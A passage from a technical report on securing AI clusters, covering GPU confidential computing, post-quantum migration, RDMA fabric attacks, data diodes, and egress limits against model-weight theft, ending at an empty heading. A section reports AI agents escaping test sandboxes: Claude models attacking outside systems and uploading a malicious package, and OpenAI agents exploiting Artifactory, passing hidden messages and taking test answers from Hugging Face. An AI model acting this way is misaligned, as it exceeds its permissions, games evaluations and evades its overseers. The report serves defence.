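In a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations, according to VentureBeat. If an operator skips this check or ignores a failure, the key may go to the wrong machine.

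Gu and colleagues examined six routes for data between the protected virtual machine and an H100. Most bulk data and commands were encrypted, but some related information was not. For example, the host could see when the driver sent a command and could alter the markers that determine which command comes next. Altering the markers might let it repeat, skip or reorder commands. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.

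None of these leaks exposed a model's weights, but they could help someone infer what a program is doing. The researchers reported them to Nvidia. Most user data, including weights, passes through Nvidia's closed CUDA software, which the researchers could not inspect, so they had to infer that it encrypts everything it should. Another 1,042 register locations still returned values to the host in confidential mode, and Nvidia has not published what all of them do.

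The experiments used a single H100, so they did not test NVLink encryption or the newer Blackwell design. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of Blackwell's protection and assumed it was secure.

A serving program with a flaw that returns parts of its memory to users would still pass attestation if it was the expected version.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, the composition attack, in which an attacker extracts a model by controlling the order of approved operations that each have a legitimate purpose. For example, one operation might copy weights to a working area and another might send the contents of that area to the user. The accelerator could refuse any sequence that the model's owner had not approved, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Developers could also merge many small operations into larger programs and verify each program as a whole. The draft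 leaves open whether such methods would work for training and for research on a model's internals.

Another objection to Blackwell in the draft is that its memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected virtual machine on the CPU. Gu and colleagues list flaws that researchers have found in both AMD's and Intel's versions of these virtual machines. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can reach the model without attacking the GPU, so Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to enforce their own protection.

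The promise is therefore fairly credible against an intruder who has taken over the host's software, for example with a stolen administrator account. Ordinary disk encryption offers no comparable protection against such an intruder. The promise is much weaker against someone who can open the server, and it shouldn't reassure a developer who expects attacks from a capable state.

### What newer hardware adds

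Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the entire NVLink fabric. A model too large for one eight-GPU server could then run inside a single protected area, and someone who tapped a cable in the rack would see only encrypted data.

Encrypting more connections doesn't prevent composition attacks or flaws in approved code. It also doesn't protect against a forged attestation, because a customer who accepts one hands over the key. Buyers will need independent tests of the new CPUs and their memory to judge whether attacks like TEE.fail still work.

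A standard called TDISP may improve speed by letting a GPU or network card join the protected virtual machine directly, so data no longer has to pass through a shared buffer. If both devices support it, confidential workloads could again use direct RDMA between servers. The Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet offer this.

### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

All of these protections use two kinds of cryptography. In symmetric encryption, both sides have the same key. The most common method is AES, which protects disks and the links to and between GPUs. Public-key cryptography uses pairs of matching keys. It is used for SSH logins and firmware signatures, and it lets two machines agree on a symmetric key over an open network.

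A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key methods, such as RSA. Their replacements are called post-quantum cryptography. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order of June 2026, defines post-quantum cryptography as methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for the US government's most sensitive systems, has approved ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys, ML-DSA-87 for signatures and AES-256 for symmetric encryption, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. An operator that already encrypts terabytes of weights with AES-256 can therefore keep doing so. It mainly needs to change how machines exchange keys and prove their identity.

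| Part of the cluster | What must change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User logins and web connections | Key exchange and signatures in SSH and TLS | Both ends need compatible software |
| Certificates | The authorities that issue them, then the certificates | Many machines rely on the same authority |
| Stored data keys | Any public-key method that protects them | Old backups may still contain copies under the old method |
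| Software and firmware updates | The signatures and the keys that check them | Each device must accept the new method |
| Roots of trust and GPU identity keys | The algorithm in the hardware, if it is vulnerable | Replacement may require a new chip |

The last row is the most urgent for anyone buying equipment now. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports an NSA warning that hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase. On an H100, for example, Nvidia burns the GPU's identity key into the chip during manufacture. If a future attack breaks the signature method behind that key, software can't replace the key.

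New commercial products for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that can't run them must be retired by 2030, under a policy described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. For other important federal systems, the June order sets deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. These rules may not apply to private AI companies, but servers they buy today could still be running in 2030.

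CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies store encrypted traffic until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The risk to an AI developer depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A model's weights may have little commercial value after five years of progress, but medical records in its training data remain sensitive for decades. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption later won't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

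An attacker who breaks an old signature method can forge new firmware for any device that still accepts that method, but can't use the break to read past messages.

### The cryptography statements of December 2026

AI research has made this schedule less certain. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the replacement methods. According to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*, the attack is slower than existing ones at real key sizes and poses no practical threat. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest public-key methods, but it has less long-term confidence in the type of mathematics they use.

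Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it also told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to protect websites and software. For systems that can't yet change, the NSA suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It did not claim that anyone had broken the methods on its removal list, so the list doesn't show what the new discoveries were.

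On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the flaws do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November research. Both said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their most critical systems will finish migrating earlier.

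The companies have not disclosed the affected algorithms, the methods they used or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to publish.

Keeping the method secret gives defenders time, since attackers could use a published method before most organizations had replaced the affected cryptography. But it also means a cluster operator cannot tell whether the weakness affects its SSH keys, its firmware signatures or neither, or how much time it has. OpenAI and Anthropic point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy is therefore likely to provide less protection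 the longer the migration takes.

The companies' own schedule is the best public clue to how seriously they take the problem. An operator without access to the details can still list every place where its cluster uses public-key cryptography, replace the software it can, and isolate and monitor the systems it can't yet fix. MeriTalk also reports that the NSA advises buying equipment with enough processing power and memory to run different algorithms later. Anthropic's November result is a good reason to follow that advice, because the replacement algorithms may also need to be replaced one day.

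## Network protocols and boundaries inside and between clusters

Most internet encryption runs in software on the computers at each end of a connection. Accelerators exchange data too fast for software to keep up, so the network connecting them uses protocols in which the network cards handle nearly all the processing. Engineers developed these protocols for supercomputers, where one institution ran every machine, and included little protection against someone already on the network.

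### A web request and an RDMA write

When a researcher opens a web page, her computer and the server use TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which numbers packets of data and resends any that go missing. With TLS (Transport Layer Security), the server also proves its identity with a certificate, then the two machines agree on a key and encrypt everything that follows. The operating system at each end handles the connection, so it can refuse or log the connection. The operator can also have a gateway decrypt the traffic, check it and pass it on.

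All this takes processor time, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that the software can become a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. RDMA avoids this bottleneck. A program registers an area of memory with its network card, receives a key, and gives the key and the memory address to a partner on another machine. The partner's card can then send data marked with that address and key, and the receiving card writes the data straight into memory. A version called GPUDirect RDMA writes into the GPU's memory.

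In RDMA, the processor helps open and close the connection but takes no part in the transfers. Bypassing the operating system also bypasses its security features and access checks (*RoCE BALBOA*, 2025). Xing, Hsu and colleagues add that RDMA systems can't produce the audit trail an investigator would need after an attack.

Clusters mainly use two forms of RDMA, InfiniBand and RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). InfiniBand has its own cards, cables and switches. RoCE puts InfiniBand's transport protocol inside ordinary internet packets, so it works on Ethernet equipment. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada et al., 2026) calls the second version of RoCE the dominant open standard in production AI clusters.

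### How accelerators exchange gradients

The changes that an accelerator calculates for the weights at each step are called its gradient. To average their gradients, accelerators often use a method called ring all-reduce:

1. Each of N accelerators divides its gradient into N parts.
2. Each sends one part to the next accelerator in the ring, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each accelerator holds the complete sum for one part.
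3. The accelerators pass the finished sums around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until all of them have every part.
4. Each divides the sums by N and updates its copy of the weights.

If the gradient has size S, each accelerator sends

2 × S × (N − 1) ÷ N

which is almost 2S in a large ring. For a model with seven billion weights and two bytes per number, S is 14 gigabytes, so each accelerator sends about 28 gigabytes at every step. That takes 0.28 seconds on an 800-gigabit network card. Larger models also divide the weights themselves among accelerators, which requires further exchanges.

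A firewall can't sit in this path, partly because there is too much traffic to inspect. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit network card, in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. Together the cards can send 80,000 terabits a second. If one firewall could inspect a terabit a second, the operator would need 80,000 of them.

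A firewall that delayed even one packet in a million could slow the whole job, because the job waits for the slowest transfer. Newer networks also split each connection across many routes, typically 128 to 256 in the network that Araujo and colleagues describe, so a device on any one route would receive only part of its traffic.

The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that accelerator fabrics lack the inspection and enforcement points that security standards assume. Inspecting the traffic would reveal little anyway, because gradients and weights are both long lists of numbers, and a node copying weights to another node produces much the same traffic as one that is training.

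### The keys that protect a fabric

InfiniBand controls access with keys, numbers that the hardware compares before it acts on a message. A central program, the subnet manager, configures the network and assigns devices to groups called partitions. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes the main keys.

| Key | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Who may change a device's network settings |
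| Partition key (P_Key) | Which devices can communicate with each other |
| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Who may add or remove records about the network |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Which messages a device accepts without an established connection |
| Memory keys (L_Key and R_Key) | Which areas of memory a local program or a remote machine may use |

The network cards and switches enforce these keys, so according to Nvidia, even an intruder with full control of a server can't override them. This is an advantage over a software firewall, which such an intruder could switch off.

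Nvidia also states that the keys don't encrypt data. The hardware checks the key, but the key doesn't prove who sent the message. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who proposed an encrypted form of RDMA in 2020, described keys sent with each message as weak protection because an eavesdropper can read and alter the messages. If the altered data includes a program's instructions, the attacker can run code on the receiving machine.

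### ReDMArk and later attacks

In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) tested how well these protections worked against an attacker on the network or on a connected machine. They injected packets by impersonating another machine, accessed memory without permission and shut down service. Some of the weaknesses were in the design of InfiniBand-based protocols and others in particular network cards.

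To inject data into someone else's connection, an attacker must match several values that the receiving card checks, including the connection's number, the packet's sequence number and, for a memory write, the address and memory key. None of these values cryptographically proves who sent the packet. The sequence number has 24 bits, which gives about 16.8 million possibilities, few enough to try in turn. An attacker who can read the traffic can copy the values from it instead of guessing.

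The ReDMArk injection tool worked on RoCE but not on InfiniBand. *NeVerMore* (2022) described a tool that worked on both and used it against storage systems that servers access through RDMA. An attack on such a connection could alter training data or a checkpoint without compromising the computer that requested it.

Xing and colleagues soon proposed a defense called Bedrock, which puts source checks, access rules and logging into programmable switches and requires no changes to servers or network cards. In their tests, data transfers kept RDMA's normal speed. Bedrock is close to a firewall for the fabric, though it checks the sender's identity and permissions and does not interpret the data.

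The protocols themselves have changed less. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describes RDMA as lacking built-in encryption and proposes adding it in programmable switches. OpenAI and Microsoft train their latest models over MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), an extension of RoCE that handles congestion and broken links better. According to Araujo and colleagues, MRC puts the memory address and remote key in every data packet so that packets can arrive in any order. Anyone who can read one unencrypted data packet therefore learns both values. Sohan and colleagues do not include encryption in their list of MRC features, although an operator could encrypt the traffic by other means.

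These attacks only work if the attacker can send or read fabric traffic. Few people can do this in a cluster with one owner and trustworthy programs, but every customer can in a cloud that rents out whole servers. Oracle advises providers to assume that tenants will probe the network cards.

### Missing and misconfigured keys

Weak keys still separate tenants better than no keys. Researchers at SemiAnalysis tested 25 companies that rent out GPUs, and *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes two providers that had set up their InfiniBand networks incorrectly.

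One provider created a separate partition for its customer but left the default partition active. An ordinary diagnostic command listed 532 machines and other endpoints, with names that revealed other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider. The other provider set no management key and also added the testers' nodes to the default partition. The testers could see 80 nodes on the fabric, but their own four nodes could not reach one another in a basic connection test. The provider said it had hurried to supply the machines before they were ready for production.

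Seeing a machine's name is much less serious than reading its memory, but names can help an attacker map the network, and both mistakes removed a boundary that customers were relying on. In June 2026, Nvidia acknowledged that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" and blamed unfamiliarity with the technology. It introduced preset profiles that configure the keys together, and a tool that continuously checks the settings for errors.

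Nanos and colleagues found another problem in Nvidia's BlueField, a network card with its own processors and operating system. Cloud companies use it to run the firewall and routing rules that separate tenants, because a customer who controls the server shouldn't be able to change rules enforced on the card. By default, however, the card trusts the server's administrator and gives them a direct link to its internal computer. In a bare-metal cloud, the administrator is the customer. The testers found this link on at least one machine. Operators can close the link by turning on zero-trust mode, but they also need to reinstall the card's software between customers, as they do with other firmware.

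### Encrypting the fabric

MACsec and IPsec, two older methods of encrypting Ethernet traffic, don't suit a fabric with tens of thousands of endpoints. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains that both can run at terabits per second but lack features that large clusters need.

| Method | What it protects | Use in a large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One link at a time; each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again | Direct links, including some between buildings |
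| IPsec | Traffic between two network addresses or two sites | Site links; hard to scale to every pair of accelerators |
| PSP | Individual connections between network cards | Google developed it; some new AI network cards support it |
| Ultra Ethernet transport security | Traffic among a chosen group of endpoints | Optional part of a standard published in 2025 |

Google developed PSP after it began encrypting traffic between its data centers. Encrypting the traffic in software took about 0.7% of Google's processing power, according to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*. PSP moves the encryption to the network card. Each connection has its own key, which the receiving card can recompute from a master key and a number in the packet, so the card doesn't have to store millions of keys.

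Ultra Ethernet is a new network standard for AI clusters and supercomputers, and its designers drew on PSP and ReDMArk. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes its security layer. An operator places the endpoints of one or more jobs in a secure domain, and a management service gives them all the same secret key. From this key and an address, a network card can derive a separate key for each sender. The card encrypts the data with AES and adds a 16-byte tag that reveals any alteration.

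Keys wear out quickly at these speeds. Hoefler and colleagues put the safe limit at between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the assumptions about attackers. An 800-gigabit card that sends 4,096-byte packets sends about 24 million a second, so it would reach the lower limit in

2²⁷ ÷ 24.4 million ≈ 5.5 seconds

and the upper limit in about 17 minutes. If thousands of cards used one key directly, they would reach the limit much sooner. The standard therefore lets cards change their derived keys automatically as they count packets.

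Someone who extracts the shared key from one member of a domain can derive the keys of all the others, then read or forge any traffic they can reach. Giving each job its own domain would limit the damage to that job. Ultra Ethernet does not authenticate congestion signals, because switches must be able to change them, so a malicious switch could still disrupt training.

Network cards that can encrypt cluster traffic are on sale. According to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, Broadcom's 800-gigabit card encrypts with PSP at full speed. Tom's Hardware's *AMD deploys its first Ultra Ethernet ready network card* named Oracle in 2025 as one of the first cloud companies to adopt a card built for the Ultra Ethernet standard. Neither announcement shows that a large AI operator encrypts its fabric, because an operator can buy a card that supports encryption without turning encryption on.

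Sohan and colleagues extended RoCE because they expect completely new network standards to need years of compatibility work before anyone can use them at scale. The resulting protocol, MRC, borrows Ultra Ethernet's methods for spreading traffic over many routes and recovering lost packets. Its designers first adopted the features that keep GPUs busy. Encrypted NVLink protects data moving within a server or rack, but not over the longer connections that MRC handles.

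### Segmentation, air gaps and data diodes

An operator that can't inspect traffic on the fabric can still limit who connects to it. Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows traffic between them only at controlled points. An operator might put the fabric, the management network and the storage network in separate segments, and give each tenant its own partition within the fabric. Segmentation works well at those boundaries, but it can't divide a training job internally because the job's accelerators all have to exchange data.

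An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. Staff bring in data on physical media such as disks, which they need to check for malicious software.

A data diode lets data flow in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can reverse the flow. An inward diode can deliver software updates without letting model weights out, and an outward diode can export logs without letting commands in. TCP doesn't work across a diode because the receiver can't confirm that data arrived. The sender has to include redundant data or send the data more than once so that the receiver can recover from losses.

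### Test environments that reached the internet

Operators of AI systems often describe a test environment as isolated when they only intended to isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

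A less obvious failure occurred in an OpenAI research environment where AI agents had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from outside and passes them on. Nanos and colleagues give a timeline based on OpenAI's account. On May 8, 2026, an agent attacked Artifactory and found that it could store files there. Other agents began leaving messages for one another in the same place. On May 26, agents got Artifactory to send internet requests for them. OpenAI discovered the activity 39 days later, on July 4, after the agents' heavy use caused Artifactory to fail.

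OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training, but the agents found another way through within days. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained answers to the test they were working on.

A firewall would have allowed the connection between the agents and Artifactory because they needed it for their work. The environment's isolation therefore depended on the security of the software on the Artifactory server. A safer arrangement would keep approved packages on a server whose only outside connection is a data diode that lets new packages in but no data out.

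Operators therefore need to test isolation rather than rely on a network diagram. A tester inside the protected area can try to reach outside addresses directly and through the name-lookup service, package servers and management network. The tester should also list every machine with connections on both sides of the boundary. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a NIST control that requires regular attempts to get data out. Repeating the tests after each configuration change would catch errors like Anthropic's, but finding an unknown flaw in a permitted server takes a skilled attacker. An alarm on any unexpected outside connection would help in both cases.

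### Links between sites

Some developers train a model at several sites because one site can't supply enough power, cooling or space. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together in near real time. Spreading a job over several sites can also protect it against outages.

Dedicated fiber carries only one company's traffic, but it runs for long distances outside guarded buildings. Someone who reaches the cable can bend it slightly and collect the light that escapes, or cut into the link and insert equipment that alters the traffic. Guo and Tomlinson list interception and such "man-in-the-middle" attacks among the risks of training across several sites.

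Encrypting links between sites at both ends is the obvious protection, and it is much easier than encrypting the fabric inside a site, since a site has far fewer outside links than accelerators. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series on each of these links. They must come from different suppliers, so that if one has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the data. Both must pass a US government certification for cryptographic equipment. As with management processors, using two suppliers gives less protection if they share code.

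Even so, the draft restricts the use of these links for the most sensitive models. Each weight enclave must be in a single building or campus, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Small amounts of data may leave an enclave under an egress limit. Larger transfers, such as a full set of weights, must travel on encrypted physical media with guards or similar protection.

The draft calls the wider SL5 network air-gapped, even though it may link several cities. The term is accurate in that nothing connects it to outside networks. But between sites, only encryption protects its traffic from anyone who reaches the cable.

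### Could developers still train across several sites?

Thiergart and colleagues accept that banning links between enclaves might make such training impossible. They suggest that some training might still be possible, for example reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, with sites exchanging gradients once a day on physical media.

The main obstacle is how often the sites would need to exchange data, not how much. The gradient of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes, which fits on one disk. But if a training step takes 10 seconds, a conventional run exchanges gradients 8,640 times a day. With one delivery a day, each site would train alone for thousands of steps before combining its results with the others. The sites' models would diverge, and nobody has shown that a leading model trained this way would be as good as one trained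 conventionally.

How much the ban would restrict a company depends on the size of the largest single site. A company that can fit its training run on one campus loses little, but any other must accept a smaller run, wait for a larger site or break the rule. Competitors not subject to such rules wouldn't have to make that choice.

The draft leaves open whether the ban is necessary. It asks for evidence on whether long-distance links can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can, the draft could allow them, and the objection would largely disappear. If they can't, a developer that trains a model across cities can't credibly claim SL5 protection for it, whatever the developer does inside its buildings.

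### RAND's design for secure inference

Inference, or running a finished model, doesn't require constant exchanges between cities, since each site can hold its own copy of the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would only run inference. They would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes to control the direction of traffic. The designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components and the rules for exchanges between parts follow their specifications.

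This design is simpler than the SL5 draft because it covers only inference, while the draft also covers training and research. An inference center needs to accept questions and return answers, so a designer could give each direction its own one-way path, enforced by a diode. An outsider could not send commands in through the path for answers. Stolen weights could still leave through that path in small pieces disguised as answers, so the center would still need to limit outgoing data.

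RAND says developers could build such centers now with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 judgment that nobody could yet reach SL5, but the newer claim covers a much smaller task. It has not yet been tested in a finished center, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. The centers would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for many other uses.

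## Limits on computing time, requests and outgoing data

A company that sells access to a model has to accept requests from people it doesn't know and send back answers, but it can limit the amount of each in a given time. These limits help even when the company can't tell an attacker from a customer, because they cap how much either can do.

| Limit | What it caps | Harm it bounds | What it leaves open |
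|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on computing time | GPU-hours, or GPUs in use at once, per user or project | The cost of jobs that an intruder runs under a stolen login | Theft of data, which may take only minutes; programs that bypass the scheduler |
| Rate limit | Requests, or amount of text, per account | Overload, and bills run up with a stolen key | Many accounts working together |
| Egress limit | Data leaving a protected area in a given time | Theft of a whole set of weights | Theft of short secrets; imitation of the model; misuse of the model where it is |

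### Quotas on computing time

A job that uses 64 GPUs for 10 hours consumes 640 GPU-hours. Slurm can cap a project's total GPU-hours, the number of GPUs it uses at once and the length of each job, and it holds back jobs that would exceed the allowance. Kubernetes administrators can set a quota for each namespace, but this normally limits the GPUs in use at any moment, not total GPU-hours over a month.

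Suppose a thief steals the login of a researcher whose project has 5,000 GPU-hours left. At $3 per GPU-hour, the thief can waste at most $15,000. The researcher's own jobs will also stop when the allowance runs out, so the theft is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

Quotas protect large training projects much less. A thief who diverts 1% of a project's 10,000 GPUs gets $7,200 of computing time a day at the same price, and the project may never reach its limit. Copying a checkpoint takes too little computing time for any practical quota to prevent it.

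A quota also applies only to jobs that pass through the scheduler. The ShadowRay intruders sent their commands directly to Ray, on machines the owners were already paying for. Operators can look for this kind of theft by comparing each GPU's measured activity with the scheduler's records and investigating any GPU that is busy when no job is assigned to it.

### Why counting requests fails

Web services have long used rate limits to prevent overload. A common method gives each account a balance of up to B credits and adds r credits every second. Each request costs one credit, so in t seconds an account can make at most

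B + r × t

requests. This works well if all requests need about the same amount of computation, but requests to a language model vary enormously.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can read a whole prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put reading at typically 3 to 10 times the speed of writing. Suppose that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. A short question with 50 tokens and a 10-token answer then costs

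50 + 5 × 10 = 100 units

while a 200,000-token document with a 20,000-token analysis costs

200,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 300,000 units

The second request costs 3,000 times as much as the first, but a limit of 60 requests a minute treats them alike.

AI gateways, the servers that receive requests to models, can count tokens instead. Guo and Tomlinson list token tracking and rate limiting among the features that distinguish AI gateways from ordinary ones. A gateway can count the tokens in a prompt before accepting it, but it can't count the tokens in the answer until the model has generated it. One solution is to reserve enough credits for the longest permitted answer and return the unused ones afterwards.

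Even token counts don't fully measure the computation a request uses. In a standard model, part of the work grows with the square of the text's length, so a very long prompt takes more computation per token than a short one. An agent may also call the model dozens of times to answer one request.

Inputs differ in how much computation they need, and attackers can exploit this by flooding a service with the most demanding ones. Guo and Tomlinson also describe attacks on models that learn continuously from live data, in which the attacker keeps new data from arriving in time. A limit based on the amount of computation used restricts what one account can do. To withstand an attack from many accounts at once, the operator also needs a limit on the whole service and some capacity reserved for established customers.

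### Stolen keys and shared subscriptions

Customers' programs usually identify themselves to an AI service with a secret key, and whoever steals the key can run up charges on the customer's account. The software developer Simon Willison advises giving coding agents only keys to accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems. With a cap of $100 a day, a theft that goes unnoticed for a week costs at most $700.

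A spending cap can also cause an outage. If someone with a stolen key uses up the day's allowance early in the day, the customer's own programs stop too. Separate keys for separate programs limit the damage, and an alert at half the cap may leave time to cancel the stolen key.

A flat monthly fee creates another opportunity for misuse, because the customer pays the same however much they use. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in their September 2026 advisory on distillation attacks that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies recommend monitoring the ratio of usage to subscriptions, new accounts that immediately use their maximum, and individual accounts that use as much as a large business.

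### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit relies on the size of a model's weights. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 gigabits per second it leaves in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes, probably before anyone can investigate an alarm. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9 days, and at 1 megabit about 93 days.

However, the limit can't be lower than the traffic the service needs. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use an upper bound of about 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A service that writes a million tokens per second therefore sends up to 17 megabits per second. Its legitimate output alone would carry a terabyte in

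8 × 10¹² ÷ (17 × 10⁶) ≈ 470,000 seconds

or between 5 and 6 days. A 1-megabit cap would protect the weights much better, but it would also block about 94% of the answers.

A limit on outgoing data protects a model only if the model's weights are far larger than the outputs it has to send, the limit covers every route by which data can leave, and nobody can get around it by compressing the weights or using the model's answers to build an imitation.

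### Egress limits in the SL5 draft and at Anthropic

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave each weight enclave. The cap should hold even if an attacker has undetected control of the software inside. The draft leaves each organization to choose a rate, based on the size of its model, that makes theft unacceptably slow. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the necessary outputs, and requires other controls where they are not.

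The draft also suggests ways to reduce how much data leaves the enclave. A model's intermediate reasoning and the programs that process large amounts of its text can stay inside. A powerful model could also send out only a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which limit the rate of outgoing data, as one of more than 100 measures to protect its model weights, mainly against sophisticated attackers other than states. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over many of its systems. The announcement did not include specific rates. To introduce the controls, the company also had to learn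 how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

### Are the weights much larger than the outputs?

In February 2024, the AI safety organization Redwood Research made an early case for these limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. It argued that a developer's best model would probably generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights, or not vastly more, because a developer who expected much heavier use would do better to spend more on training a better model.

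The service in the example above would write a trillion tokens in under 12 days, so this estimate would soon be far too low for a model with a trillion weights. Redwood Research called the ratio of tokens to weights its main uncertainty, and expected its proposal to work less well for cheaper models in heavy use. The author estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft without physical entry, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

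Compression can make the outputs smaller. If the protected data center and a gateway outside both have the same weak model, the center only needs to send what the weak model would not have predicted. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used this method to reduce chatbot text to 18% of its original 17 bits per token, and to 9% with versions of the weak model adapted to particular subjects. At 9%, the service's million tokens per second need about 1.5 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte takes about 60 days to leave. But both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because small rounding differences between machines can make the rest of an answer unreadable.

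They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and receives only ten bits in reply. On programming problems that only larger models had solved, the small model corrected 38% of its answers. But it corrected 36% even when it answered the questions itself, so most of the improvement came from checking its own work. On the hardest general questions, it corrected 8% with the large model's answers and 6.5% with its own, so this method is far from replacing a large model's full answers.

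### Does the limit cover every exit?

If each of 1,000 servers has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls them all can send 10 gigabits per second and take a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the protected area. It also has to cover the management network, backups, software repositories, and the dedicated nodes that move bulk data between sites.

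Redwood Research proposed a building with a single entrance for people, power and cables. Several independent devices would count the data on each outgoing fiber, and guards would search everyone who left. The operator would also have to account for information hidden in the timing of messages. Limits on outgoing data depend on physical controls because someone can bypass the network by carrying out a terabyte on a pocket-sized disk.

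An attacker who controls the servers can also use the model there, without the usual monitoring, and send out the results instead of the weights. Redwood Research considered this less harmful than losing the weights but still a serious problem.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A cap on outgoing data limits its volume, regardless of its content. An attacker who controls the servers that run the model can use steganography to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to represent a 0 or a 1. The attacker then collects the answers through ordinary customer accounts.

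Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking answers on a separate, well-protected server. A model chooses each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The checking server runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, and compares its choices with the words in the answer. This takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the server can process all the words of the finished text in parallel.

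Because of rounding differences, even unaltered answers don't always match exactly, so an attacker can still hide a little data in them. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the stolen model might have lost much of its value.

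The check works only if the attacker doesn't also control the checking server. It can't detect a leak that is part of the model's normal behavior, because the checking server would produce the same answer.

### Can a thief shrink the weights?

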